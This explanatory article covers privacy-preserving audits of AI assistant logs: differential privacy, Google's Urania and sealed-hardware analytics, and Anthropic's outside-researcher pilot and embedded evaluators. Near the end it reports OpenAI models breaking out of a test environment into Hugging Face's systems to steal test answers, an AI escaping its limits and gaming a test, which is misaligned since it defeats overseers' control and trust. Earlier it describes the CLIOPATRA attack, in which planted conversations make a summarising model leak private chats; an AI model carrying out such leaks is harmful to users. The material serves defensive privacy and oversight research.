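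Annamalai and colleagues don't accept that the attack is impractical. They argue that Clio's protection now rests mainly on the difficulty of inserting many conversations, potentially millions, and they cite Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report as evidence that malicious actors already send traffic on that scale. They also object that Anthropic considered the wrong attackers, since an outside researcher in the pilot, or an acquaintance of one, could know the question in advance. Anthropic did consider a malicious researcher, but only one who tries to sneak something into the study's design, and it considered planted chats only from someone who doesn't know the design. An attacker who knew the design and could also plant chats would avoid some of the obstacles on Anthropic's list, though not the random sampling.

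In *Research highlight*, the privacy consultant Damien Desfontaines describes the attack as a clever new version of a very old one and criticizes Anthropic for missing it in 2024. He argues that people should treat privacy claims like claims about a new form of encryption, which nobody takes seriously without a precise description of the attacker. This standard is sensible, though it also benefits his business, since he sells advice on such systems.

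Desfontaines also conceded that Clio might be safe enough in practice, because Anthropic probably had good internal security, sampled the conversations and did not share the data publicly. But he wrote that before the pilot, and since August 2026 Anthropic has published clusters that anyone can download. Anthropic's threat model contains much of the analysis he had asked for, but Anthropic dismissed the risk of planted conversations by argument alone. The Imperial team could not have tried planting any, because it received the clusters after the runs had finished.

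## Adding a mathematical privacy guarantee

An attacker can defeat a minimum group size by filling the group with fake members, and a model that checks summaries for leaks can miss some. Differential privacy instead adds random noise to the results so that nobody can be very sure whether one person's data went into them, whatever else they know. Cynthia Dwork and three colleagues introduced the idea in 2006. But the noise hides rare events most thoroughly, and auditors are often looking for rare events.

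### The definition

Take two sets of conversations, x and x′, that are identical except that one of them contains one extra conversation. A randomised method M of producing results is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set E of possible results:

Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

Leaving δ aside, the guarantee limits how much one conversation can change the probability of any published result. The number ε, called the privacy budget, sets that limit. With an ε of 0.1, the conversation can change the probability by a factor of at most 1.11. With an ε of 1 the maximum factor is 2.72, and with an ε of 5 it is about 148.

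The same factor limits what a reader can learn. Suppose Marta Lindqvist's sister thinks there is a 50% chance that one of Marta's conversations is in the data. Results published with an ε of 1 could justify raising her estimate to at most 73%. With an ε of 5, the maximum is 99.3%.

The δ allows for a small chance that the limit fails. It has to be much smaller than one divided by the number of conversations. A program that published each conversation in full with a probability of 1 in 100,000 would satisfy the definition with a δ of 0.00001. On a sample of 250,000 conversations, it would publish two or three on average.

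The limit holds even if the attacker wrote every other conversation in the data. If the attacker wrote 49 of the 50 conversations in a group, they still have to work out from a noisy count whether the true count is 49 or 50.

Differential privacy doesn't stop people from learning general facts. If an audit finds that the assistant usually gives in when people on methotrexate ask about wine, Marta's sister may guess that it gave in to Marta. But she could have guessed the same if the company had left Marta's conversation out of the audit. Differential privacy also isn't meant to hide what many users' conversations have in common, such as the phrases that led the Imperial College team to an open-source project. The company still holds the raw logs, which an employee could read or a court could demand. Adding noise also doesn't correct the counts if a classifier mislabels conversations.

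### Noise on a count

The noise added to a count usually comes from the Laplace distribution, which is symmetric and peaks at zero. Its density at z is proportional to e^(−|z|/b), where b is the scale, and its standard deviation is about 1.4b. One conversation can change a count by at most 1, so a scale of 1/ε is enough to give ε-differential privacy.

Suppose ε is 1 and the true count is either 312 or 313, depending on whether one Norwegian's conversation is included. If the company publishes 315, the noise was either 3 or 2, with probabilities proportional to e⁻³ and e⁻². The ratio between them is e, or about 2.72, and no published figure could favour one true count over the other by a larger ratio. The noise has a standard deviation of only 1.4, so the auditor loses almost no accuracy.

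Budgets add up when a company answers several questions about the same data. Knop and Liu (2025), in *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use*, give the simplest case, in which two analyses with a budget of ε each have a combined budget of 2ε. The budgets add because each analysis can change the odds by a factor of e^ε, and these factors multiply. An auditor who keeps refining a question on one sample will eventually use up the budget, and the company must then stop answering or draw new data.

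Anything computed from the noisy results alone, such as a ranking or a written summary, uses no further budget. Groups that don't overlap also share one budget, so a facet with five fixed answers uses no more budget than a yes-or-no question.

### Protecting a whole user

So far the guarantee protects one conversation, but many people have dozens. If Marta asks about her illness in thirty conversations, hiding any one of them doesn't help her much. An ε of 1 per conversation becomes up to 30 for all thirty together.

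To protect all of a user's conversations together, the company limits how many each user can contribute and increases the noise to match. Razeghi (2026) proves in *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* that with a cap of B conversations per user, Laplace noise of scale B/ε is enough. This applies when the privacy guarantee compares the data with and without one user. If the guarantee instead covers swapping one user for another, the noise scale has to double.

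Suppose an audit covers 250,000 conversations, each user may contribute up to 20 of them, and ε is 1. The noise then has a scale of 20 and a standard deviation of about 28.

| True count | Share of conversations | Where 95% of published counts would fall |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.01% | −35 to 85 |
| 250 | 0.1% | 190 to 310 |
| 2,500 | 1% | 2,440 to 2,560 |
| 25,000 | 10% | 24,940 to 25,060 |

The noise barely affects the count of 25,000, but it makes the count of 25 so unreliable that the company would publish a negative number about one time in seven.

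Suppose the auditor asks seventeen such questions. If each has an ε of 1, the total is 17, and e¹⁷ is about 24 million. Someone who had thought there was a one-in-a-million chance that a user's data was included could end up 96% sure. To keep the total at 1, the company would have to give each question an ε of 1/17, which raises the standard deviation to about 480. The auditor then couldn't distinguish counts below roughly 1,000, or 0.4% of the sample, from zero. The auditor could still measure a rate like the 9% that Anthropic found for sycophancy in guidance conversations, but not the 0.076% that Sharma and colleagues found for severe distortion of reality, which corresponds to only 190 conversations.

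Adding the budgets is the most pessimistic way to account for them. If the company accepts a small δ and uses normally distributed noise, the noise grows with the square root of the number of questions. By the standard formula, with a δ of one in a million, the standard deviation falls only from about 480 to 440 for seventeen questions, but from about 14,000 to 2,400 for 500 questions.

### What the noise does to an audit of rare conduct

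The auditor can reduce the problem by using more data, because the noise doesn't grow with the sample. If the conduct occurs in 1 in 10,000 conversations, an auditor asking a single question with a cap of 20 and an ε of 1 needs about 2.8 million conversations for the noise to be a tenth of the count.

Lowering the cap also helps. With one conversation per user, the reported count for the 25 cases would usually fall between 22 and 28. But the sample would contain very little from heavy users, who may be most at risk of becoming dependent on the assistant.

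*Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system that sets such caps automatically. It uses a random part of the data to set the cap near the 83rd percentile of what each upload contributes. This step needs noise too. Suppose an attacker wants to know whether Alice's upload counts towards one category or two, and mixes it with 82 uploads that count towards one category and 17 that count towards two. The exact 83rd percentile is then the number of categories that Alice's upload counts towards.

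Differential privacy hides the difference between zero cases and one, so no setting will help an auditor who needs to know whether something happened even once. With an ε of 1, no test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time can detect a single real case more than 13.6% of the time.

Noisy counts are more useful for setting upper limits. In the example with 25 cases, the published count would rarely exceed 85. Allowing another 60 for noise gives a ceiling of 145 cases. The auditor could then report that the conduct occurred in fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the sampled conversations, but couldn't show from the published count that it occurred at all.

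### How Urania writes private summaries

It is harder to protect text than counts. Anthropic's 2024 paper on Clio acknowledged that its rich descriptions made formal guarantees difficult to apply. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, present a Google system that gets round this by not letting the model that writes the descriptions see any conversations. It works as follows:

1. A model summarises each conversation in up to 20 words, and an embedding model turns the summary into a vector.
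2. A private version of k-means finds the centres of the groups, with enough noise that no single conversation can move them much. The software assigns each conversation to its nearest centre but doesn't publish the assignments.
3. The software adds noise to the size of each group and drops the groups that fall below a threshold. An empty group occasionally passes by luck, and the software gives it random keywords.
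4. For a sample of the conversations in each remaining group, a model picks up to five keywords per conversation from a fixed list of about 200.
5. The software counts the keywords in each group, adds noise to the counts and keeps the most frequent ones.
6. Another model writes a name and description for the group from those keywords alone.

Marta's conversation might contribute "medication" and "alcohol". Her museum could affect the summary only if "museum" were on the list and either enough other conversations in the group shared that word or the noise happened to get it selected. The last model never receives Marta's text, so hidden instructions in a planted chat can't make it reveal that text.

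The keyword list must not leak private information either. The researchers tried building it from public chats in WildChat. They also tried building it from the private conversations, with added noise and a separate privacy budget.

If the list is already fixed, Urania's guarantee is the sum of three budgets, one for clustering, one for group sizes and one for keyword counts:

ε = ε(clustering) + ε(sizes) + ε(keywords)

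The δ comes only from the clustering. The first step uses no privacy budget because it handles each conversation separately and publishes nothing. The last step uses none because it works only from noisy results. The groups don't overlap, so a single keyword budget covers all of them.

### How useful the summaries are

Liu and colleagues ran Urania on LMSYS-Chat-1M and compared it with a simplified copy of Clio that has no formal guarantee. They measured how many of the topics in the copy's summaries also appeared in Urania's. They also had a model judge which summary in each pair better described the original conversation.

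| ε for clustering | ε for keywords | Total, with 1 for group sizes | Topics covered | Model preferred Urania |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | No noise | No limit | 91% | Not tested |
| 10 | 5 | 16 | 72% | 62% |
| 8 | 4 | 13 | 46% | 65% |
| 4 | 2 | 7 | 27% | 69% |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 8% | 64% |

These totals leave out another ε of 1 that the researchers spent on building the keyword list.

Most of the loss comes from the noise, since Urania without noise covered 91% of the topics. The noise damages the clustering most. The number of groups fell from about 3,700 at the weakest privacy setting to about 300 at the strongest, partly because noise put some cluster centres where there were no conversations. Between the two weakest settings, the number of summaries fell by only 11% while topic coverage fell by 36%. Liu and colleagues suspect that the clustering systematically excludes certain kinds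 of conversation, but they couldn't identify which kinds from their evaluation. This is a serious gap for an auditor, because an unusual kind of failure could be among the missing topics.

Coverage also depends on the keyword list. A list that a language model helped to choose raised coverage from 46% to 59% with the same budgets for clustering, sizes and keywords.

The model's preference for Urania's summaries is weak evidence that they are good. When a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, the simplified Clio filed the conversation under Russian language support, while Urania filed it under AI-powered applications and open-source technology. When a model scored the summaries separately on a scale of 1 to 5, both systems averaged below 1.4. Liu and colleagues suggest that people might be better than the model at noticing the loss of detail.

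An auditor could add words for conduct to the list, such as "flattery" or "changed its answer", but a fixed list would still miss unexpected conduct, as OpenAI's fixed labels do.

### Attacks on Urania

Liu and colleagues also tested for leaks. They made a set of 100 synthetic conversations, one of them sensitive, and tried to tell from the summaries whether the sensitive one had been included. On a scale where random guessing scores 0.5, the attack scored 0.53 against Urania with an ε of 21, and 0.58 against the version without a guarantee. Knop and Liu call this evidence of significantly stronger protection, but it is very weak. With only 200 runs for each system, a gap of 0.05 could easily be chance, and the attack barely worked even on the version without a guarantee.

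The test by Annamalai and colleagues is more informative because their CLIOPATRA attack had already worked on Clio. They ran it against a worst-case version of Urania whose keyword list was the list of possible diseases. These are the shares of the attacker's confident answers that were correct:

| Models running the system | Clio | Urania, ε = 50 | Urania, ε = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 100% | 100% | 51% |
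| Gemma | 100% | 71% | 15% |
| LLaMA | 100% | 58% | 35% |
| Claude | 100% | 65% | 48% |

The attacker could trust every answer against Clio. With an ε of 25, noise sometimes put an unrelated disease in the summary, so about half or more of the answers were wrong with every set of models.

Both values of ε give very weak guarantees. Since e²⁵ is about 72 billion, the formal guarantee rules out almost nothing, and the test measured how well the noise happened to work against one particular attack. Annamalai and colleagues say that such values would probably be inadequate in practice and that they chose them mainly for comparison with Clio's privacy auditor. Desfontaines, the privacy consultant who wrote about the attack, judged that an ε of 25 was apparently necessary for reasonable usefulness. Urania's own results, some of which were poor, came from total ε values between 4 and 16, plus 1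 for the keyword list.

The strength of the protection depends heavily on the size of ε. Suppose a group contains one real disease, mentioned once, and the list has 46 others that nobody mentioned. Each conversation can contribute one keyword. If the keyword count has an ε of 10, the noise has a scale of 0.1, and the chance that noise raises any of the 46 counts to 1 is only about 1 in 1,000. The real disease will nearly always have the highest count. With an ε of 1, at least one of the 46 will almost certainly exceed 1, and the attacker learns little.

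### Urania on real conversations

In November 2026, Google published a study that used Urania on real Gemini traffic. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM…* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2.1 million conversations in which people had made or edited images. Urania sorted them into about 800 groups, and a model answered 21 yes-or-no questions about each conversation, such as whether the user asked for different lighting. The researchers did not look at any individual prompts or images and, as an extra precaution, left out groups with fewer than 50 conversations.

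They report a total ε of at most 0.04 and a δ of zero. This guarantee is far stronger than any in the original Urania experiments, partly because of random sampling. If each conversation has a probability q of entering the sample, an analysis with a budget of ε has an effective budget of ln(1 + q(e^ε − 1)). With a sampling rate of 1 in 1,000, for example, an ε of 3.7 becomes about 0.04. The calculation holds only if nobody knows which conversations were sampled.

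This study's guarantee protects each conversation individually. For someone with 50 conversations in the traffic, ε could rise to 2, which is still reasonable.

The 21 questions are facets, so an audit could ask about the assistant's conduct in the same form. But noise and rarity limited what the study could show. The noise made it impossible to compare the wording of prompts precisely across categories, and humour and memes "did not register" in the marketing conversations. That gap is harmless in a study of how people make logos, but if the question had been about unsafe advice, readers would need to know whether it was absent or just too rare to detect.

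### Text summaries that protect whole users

Liu and colleagues left user-level protection for later work. It is hard to add to Urania because one person with many conversations can affect the cluster centres, group sizes and keywords at once.

Razeghi's DP-SPIN, published in September 2026, avoids this by using a list of concepts fixed in advance from public or separate data, instead of forming groups from the conversations. Each conversation gets one point, which a model divides among a few concepts, perhaps 0.5 for "medication" and 0.5 for "alcohol". The software adds up each user's points and scales them down if they exceed the cap. With a cap of 20, a user with 60 points would have each concept's total divided by three. This keeps the balance between the user's topics, whereas picking 20 conversations at random could lose some topics.

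The software then adds noise to each concept's total and publishes the largest noisy totals. A language model writes a report from those figures alone, and a program rejects drafts that mention other concepts or make comparisons the figures don't support. Urania has no such check, so its summaries could contain claims that the keywords don't justify.

DP-SPIN also handles labels more carefully than a method that only adds noise to a table. If a model had read the private conversations and proposed a category called "harbour museum directors on methotrexate", the label would expose Marta no matter what number appeared beside it. Fixing the labels before the model reads the conversations prevents this, but has the same drawback as Urania's keyword list. Razeghi tested the user-level version on Amazon and Yelp reviews. Chat logs may be harder because one conversation can cover many subjects.

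### Google's provably private insights

All these methods assume that the company really adds the noise and that nobody reads the conversations beforehand. Users' phones could add noise before sending anything, so users wouldn't have to trust the company, but the noise from each phone would accumulate. In a yes-or-no count of 250,000 people with an ε of 1, the noise would have a standard deviation of about 480, compared with 1.4 if the company added noise once to the total.

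A trusted execution environment makes it possible to add noise only once without having to trust the company. The environment is a sealed part of a processor that hides its memory from the machine's owner and can prove to outsiders which program it is running. As Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI*, the proof relies on a digest, a short code computed from the software the hardware has loaded. The hardware signs the digest with a key that traces back to its manufacturer. The recipient checks the signature and compares the digest with that of the program they expect.

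In October 2025, *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) announced a Google system that combines sealed hardware with differential privacy. Google first used it for Recorder, a transcription app on Pixel phones, to learn what people were recording, such as reminders or business meetings. It covers only users who have turned on a setting called "Improve for everyone".

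In the system Cheu and colleagues describe, the phone encrypts a transcript and attaches a policy that lists the programs allowed to process it. A sealed key service holds the decryption keys and releases them only to those programs. Before uploading, the phone checks that the key service's software and the policy both appear in a public log, so Google can't quietly give one user a different version. Inside the sealed hardware, a small model called Gemma 3 4B assigns the transcript to a category, and the software clears the model's working state before the next upload. Another program adds up the categories and applies the noise, and only the noisy totals leave the hardware.

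The policy also limits how many times the system can use each upload, which stops Google from repeating a question until the noise averages out. The key service keeps a record of these uses. Restarting the service to wipe that record would also destroy the keys, making the uploads unreadable.

Analysts can change the question they ask the model without weakening the guarantee. Even a question designed to single out one person produces only noisy totals. Auditors could ask whether a user was frustrated or whether a summary was accurate, both of which Google suggests.

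Lagzdin and Ramage describe the protection as user-level, with an ε of 1, but according to Cheu and colleagues, the system treats each upload as a separate unit. The two descriptions agree only if each user makes one upload in the period covered. If a phone uploaded five times, an ε of 1 per upload could mean an ε of up to 5 for the user. Google plans to attach an encrypted identifier to uploads so that the software can combine each user's data before applying the cap.

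### What users still have to trust

Sealed hardware replaces trust in the company's staff with trust in the people who make the chip and check the code. Google's design assumes that the chip's manufacturer is independent of Google and doesn't collude with it, and that the chip works as advertised. *Towards Provably Private Insights into GenAI Use* (Tandon, 2026) acknowledges known attacks on current hardware. Even without breaking into the hardware, an operator might learn something from the length of an encrypted file, the time a program takes to run or the program's pattern of memory access. Cheu and colleagues say their system doesn't yet prevent such leaks.

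*Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026) describes a newer Google design that combines sealed hardware with secure aggregation, a form of encryption meant to reveal only the total of many people's data. This could reduce reliance on the chip.

Someone also has to read the code, because the hardware proves only which program is running, and that program could still send private data out of the sealed environment. Google has published its code so that outsiders can check it.

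Shiina and colleagues propose an extra safeguard for AI assistants that run inside sealed hardware. Before any user's data leaves the hardware, the software must record exactly what is being sent, to whom and why, in a log the user can inspect. In their test with an AI agent, the safeguard made tasks only 0.44% slower. The design doesn't yet cover results that combine several users' data, as most audit results do.

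Google's system is also small compared with the audits in earlier sections. In June 2026, Tandon reported that it ran only on ordinary processors, with the same small model and up to roughly 100,000 inputs per batch. A model of that size can probably tell a reminder from a business meeting, but it may not reliably detect when an assistant gave in without good reason. Graphics chips with sealed environments can run larger models, and Google plans to use them.

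An assistant's logs also differ from recordings on a phone in that the company normally holds them already. Sealing the analysis can keep the audit's staff from reading the conversations, but it doesn't remove the company's own copy.

### When only vetted auditors see the results

Noise distorts the results most when the conduct is rare, so a company and its auditor have to decide whether the auditor should receive noisy figures.

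There is a good case for giving a vetted auditor exact counts. The company knows who the auditor is, can limit what they take away and can sue if they break the agreement. If the auditor is also reading 300 redacted transcripts, blurring the counts adds little protection, since the transcripts reveal far more. Blurring could also prevent the auditor from telling whether there were 25 serious failures or none. Desfontaines accepts that differential privacy isn't always necessary, but thinks anyone who does without it should explain why.

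The case for adding noise is that vetting may not keep the results, or knowledge of the study, within a small group. Someone who knows a study's design could plant conversations tailored to it, and Annamalai and colleagues think privacy tests should assume stronger attackers than those that seem most practical today. A court could also order an auditor to hand over exact tables. If several auditors hold such tables, someone who obtains two of them can subtract one from the other, and no privacy budget limits what the difference reveals.

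The two positions are easier to reconcile if the company treats the auditor's working figures separately from the published ones. The auditor can work with exact counts on the company's premises, and the company can add noise to the figures in the public report. The public report then has a formal privacy guarantee, and the auditor can still investigate rare cases.

The guarantee holds only if the auditor chooses what to publish before seeing the exact figures. Suppose the auditor adds a table about Norway because one Norwegian's conversation stood out. The presence of the table then reveals something about that person, and adding noise to its cells can't hide it. The auditor and the company should therefore agree on which figures to publish before anyone runs the counts.

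## Ways of letting outsiders examine the logs

Only a court or regulator can force an AI company to open its logs, so most outsiders depend on the access the company offers. That access varies in what the outsider sees, who picks the questions, who runs the analysis and who can stop publication.

| Arrangement | What the outsider sees | Who picks the questions | Who runs the analysis | Who can stop publication |
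|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released dataset | Everything in the release | Anyone | Anyone | Nobody |
| Outsiders' questions, run by the company | Descriptions and counts of groups | The outsider, with the company's approval | The company | The company, on agreed grounds |
| Secure room | Records, on machines the company controls | The outsider, within an agreement | The outsider | Whoever checks what leaves the room |
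| Remote query system | Results of approved programs | The outsider, with approval for each program | The company's servers, using the outsider's code | The company, by refusing a program or a result |
| Staff-like access | Much of what employees see | The outsider, within an agreed scope | The outsider, often with the company's tools | Depends on the contract, from redactions to a full veto |
| Court order | Whatever the judge orders | The opposing party | That party's lawyers and experts | The court, through a confidentiality order |

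Publishing the logs gives outsiders the most freedom to study them, but the company can never take them back. In August 2006, AOL published about 20 million web searches by some 650,000 people, with each account name replaced by a number. Within days, Barbaro and Zeller traced one of the numbers to a 62-year-old widow in Georgia (*A Face Is Exposed for AOL Searcher No. 4417749*, 2006). Chats usually reveal far more about a person than searches of three or four words.

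AI companies now tend to release results for groups of conversations. Anthropic published the data behind its 2026 pilot exactly as the outside researchers received it. A sceptic can use this data to check the researchers' interpretation of the clusters, but not how fairly the clusters describe the underlying conversations.

### How the 2026 pilot worked

Anthropic's pilot is the fullest example so far of a company running outsiders' questions on its own logs. It began in February 2026 with three partners: the Social and Language Technologies Lab at Stanford, the Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford, and METR. Anthropic says it chose them because they had expertise it lacked, and because it already had relationships with them and trusted them to cope with the problems of a pilot.

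Each study went through these stages:

1. Anthropic sent the group a primer on what its tool could do, and the two sides drew up a collaboration agreement.
2. The group submitted a proposal with its research questions and a full set of facets and settings. Anthropic's Societal Impacts team helped put the questions into a form the tool could run and looked for legal risks.
3. Anthropic ran the facets on WildChat, and the group had a last chance to revise them.
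4. Anthropic's legal and privacy teams reviewed the final design.
5. Anthropic ran the study on about 250,000 conversations with consumer users. The researchers never operated the tool themselves.
6. Anthropic's staff read every cluster name and description before passing the results on.
7. The group had about 60 days to analyse the results and share a first write-up, which Anthropic checked.

The sixth stage gave Anthropic the most control over what the researchers saw. Its staff looked for poor-quality output and for risks to privacy and safety. They altered or removed 1.9% of the open-ended clusters in the Stanford study, 1.8% in METR's and 3.33% in the Oxford study, not counting the facet that Anthropic withheld. These clusters held about 3% to 4% of the conversations in each study.

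Anthropic gave the researchers a short reason for each change. The Societal Impacts team, which ran the pilot, made the final decision on what to share. That is probably better for the researchers than leaving it to lawyers or a press office, but the team still works for the company being studied.

The agreements limited Anthropic's review to four subjects: users' privacy, information that could help people break its usage policies, its own confidential information, and research accuracy. Reviewing for accuracy could be a problem because a company can call any finding it dislikes inaccurate. Anthropic says it checked only how the write-ups described the method, the tool and the data, and that the corrections it requested were to descriptions of the tool's methodology.

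### What the three groups found

The Stanford group studied how people divide work with Claude. It found that people often delegated consequential tasks, most often when seeking professional guidance, particularly on legal and financial questions. In nearly three-quarters of conversations, the person set the direction and Claude assisted. People usually adapted what Claude produced instead of using it word for word. Friction was common and often helped, because a poor first attempt led people to clarify what they wanted.

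The Oxford group studied how people seem to feel while using Claude. In its early results, users were more positive when Claude was warm, became more intellectually engaged when it was eccentric, and pushed back when it refused or disagreed. The relationships among states such as absorption, frustration and enjoyment resembled those in a separate study of ordinary web browsing.

These results come closest to an audit of conduct, since they describe Claude's behavior as well as the user's. But Claude judged both sides of each conversation from the same text. If a cheerful exchange leads it to rate both sides more favorably, warmth and good moods will appear together even if neither affects the other. The direction of any effect is also unclear, because irritable users may ask for things that Claude refuses.

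METR compared the time coding tasks took using Claude to Claude's estimates of how long they would have taken without AI. Its preliminary results suggest that newer models save considerably more time than older ones. To check these estimates, METR compared Claude's guesses with known completion times from an earlier study of developers and found that the two were correlated.

A correlation doesn't show that Claude's guesses are the right size. If Claude guessed double the true time for every task, the correlation would still be perfect. Suppose a task would take 60 minutes without AI, and Claude guesses 120. If an older model gets it done in 30 minutes and a newer one in 20, the true speedups are 2 and 3, but METR would calculate 4 and 6. The newer model is 1.5 times as fast either way, so METR's finding about newer models is more reliable than any figure for the total time saved.

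When Anthropic announced these results in August, the Oxford group and METR were still working on their papers.

### How independent the pilot was

Anthropic believes this was the first time outside researchers had run public, independent studies on an AI company's own usage data. The researchers had real independence, considerably more than outsiders had before. They chose subjects Anthropic says it would not have thought of, and Anthropic had no right to suppress a finding for being unflattering.

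The pilot was still a study of how people use Claude. Nobody tested Claude's conduct against Anthropic's constitution, and no outsider saw a transcript. Anthropic picked the partners, so the pilot can't show how Anthropic would treat a group it didn't already trust. METR had other work with Anthropic and would later gain much deeper access to the company. A group that hopes to be invited back has some reason to soften its criticism, though nothing suggests that METR did.

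METR's proposal resembled a study that Anthropic's economists were already doing, and Anthropic put the two teams in touch. Anthropic says the contact improved both teams' work. But the contact also makes agreement between their results less convincing, because teams that discuss their work may end up making the same assumptions.

Anthropic found the pilot slow by its own standards, with a lot of staff time required, and is still deciding whether it can expand the program. For now, interested researchers can fill in a form. The process would be particularly awkward for an audit of flattery, because the auditor gets only one run on real data. Anthropic could reserve a few thousand conversations for a trial run and report only how many received each of a fixed set of answers. Checking five such counts for privacy takes much less time than checking hundreds of written descriptions, and the auditor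 would learn before the full run if nearly every conversation had come back as "cannot tell".

### Secure rooms and remote queries

In a secure room, the auditor works directly with the records on a machine the company controls and takes away only results that someone has checked. OpenAI's clean room for linking ChatGPT use to people's jobs was similar, though the researchers couldn't see any individual's records. If an audit's secure room allowed the auditor to read transcripts, and the auditor had a legal basis for doing so, they could read the ones behind a suspicious count and rewrite a bad question the same day.

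When the company controls the machine, an auditor can also lose work. In the copyright case that The New York Times and other newspapers brought against OpenAI, the newspapers' experts searched the company's training data on two virtual machines that OpenAI provided. In November 2024 the newspapers' lawyers told the court that OpenAI's engineers had erased the experts' programs and search results from one of the machines. The lawyers said they had no reason to think this was deliberate, and OpenAI blamed a change of settings that the newspapers had requested. Auditors who work on a company's machine should at least have the right to keep copies of their own code and notes elsewhere.

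A remote query system lets an auditor analyze the logs without direct access to them. OpenMined, a non-profit, develops free software for this. The company first publishes a mock dataset with the same structure as the real one but invented contents. The auditor writes a program that works on the mock data and submits it. Someone at the company reads the program and, if they approve it, runs it on the real data and returns the result.

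*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes two projects that used OpenMined's software. In one, outside researchers studied the recommendation algorithms of LinkedIn and the video site Dailymotion. The other, with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, tested a way to evaluate a model while keeping both the model and the test questions secret. Neither project studied users' chats with an assistant.

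Unlike Anthropic's pilot, the approach would let a chat auditor choose the judge. The auditor's program could include an openly available model from another company and use it to answer the flattery facet. But mock conversations would be a poor guide to the strange things that happen in real ones, so the auditor would probably need several attempts. Each result that leaves the system would also need a minimum group size or added noise, because otherwise a program could return a transcript.

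### What embedded evaluators may see

Since September 2026, companies have begun to offer a few outsiders access similar to their employees'. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that these outsiders, called embedded evaluators, can watch a model develop during training, follow the decisions about its release and talk directly to employees. They can also check whether the company is keeping its safety commitments, and report incidents.

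The argument for this access is that outsiders have usually arrived too late, and until recently often tested only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models that summer, because the behavior arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every place a model runs, and nobody can check those by prompting the model. This reasoning holds even though Apollo has an interest in it, since it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator itself.

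Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team has six people. They work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment, and their access to internal tools is similar to that of the company's own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings. It can require redaction of sensitive information in categories set in advance, but it decides what falls into those categories.

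OpenAI followed in mid-November. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), it announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a non-profit that builds tools for examining AI models) and Goodfire (a company that studies how models work internally). The groups each work within an agreed scope and publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

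It is unclear whether any of these evaluators can read users' conversations. Even evaluators with access like an employee's may not be able to, because most employees can't. METR's team, for example, could have every tool that the risk-assessment staff use without seeing any conversations.

The published work from these arrangements has so far covered other topics. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI speeds up research inside the company. METR could share its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it was protecting information that could help competing developers. METR describes Anthropic's right to redact as covering any non-public information, which sounds broader than a list of categories set in advance. METR had kept the right to tell readers that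 material was redacted and whether its findings depended on that material, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published two weeks earlier under older terms, was based only on a report that Anthropic had written. The company could have redacted any part of the review or blocked it completely, but it redacted nothing. Jurkovic and colleagues had seen much less of what Anthropic wanted to keep secret, so the lack of redactions doesn't show that the older terms were more open. Heavy redaction can be a sign that the evaluator got close to something important, but it still leaves readers having to take the conclusions on trust.

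This should be less of a problem for an audit of flattery, because a competitor would learn little from knowing that an assistant gives in during 9% of arguments. The company might have a better case for redacting a system prompt or the chain of thought, and the auditor could describe what these contained without printing them.

Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way of paying them. It wants evaluators to hold no equity in the company and not to depend on it financially. Accenture is too large to depend on Anthropic, but it earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it benefits when they trust the models it evaluates. METR's *Updates* reports that METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, which should help it withstand losing a company's goodwill.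 EconoTimes reports that Anthropic plans to propose by December 15 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence.

Letting evaluators work on the premises also reduces the risk that users' conversations will be stolen, because an auditor who keeps copies of transcripts elsewhere creates a second place to steal them from. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole one of its keys for using public AI models, and that in May attackers probed its systems and failed to reach internal data through a connection it had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, and it treated both incidents as near misses.

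### What an incident investigation needs

METR set out what deeper access might involve in a note of July 28, 2026, *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*. It wrote the note after OpenAI admitted that its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to be able to:

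- run every model involved and try to reproduce the behavior in similar situations
- read complete transcripts, or use the original environments to reconstruct what happened
- interview staff
- run classifiers over the training data, for example to see how often similar incidents occurred in training

For the most thorough investigations, METR also suggests retraining a model without part of its training data to see whether that part caused the behavior. A full investigation could take weeks or months, so METR suggests that a narrower one could establish the basic facts first.

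Most items on this list would help someone investigating a serious failure with users. Suppose an assistant had encouraged several people's delusions. Group counts could show that this happened, but only the full transcripts would show how the assistant came to do so in each conversation. Running the model on the same conversations would show whether it was likely to happen again. A search of the training data might show that the company had rewarded replies that agreed with distressed users.

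The investigation that METR and Redwood Research later did at OpenAI fell well short of this list. OpenAI planned a two-day on-site visit, but invited the investigators back twice when the data proved insufficient. They could examine activity from one week in July, and they couldn't run the model mainly responsible because OpenAI had shut it down and restricted access to it.

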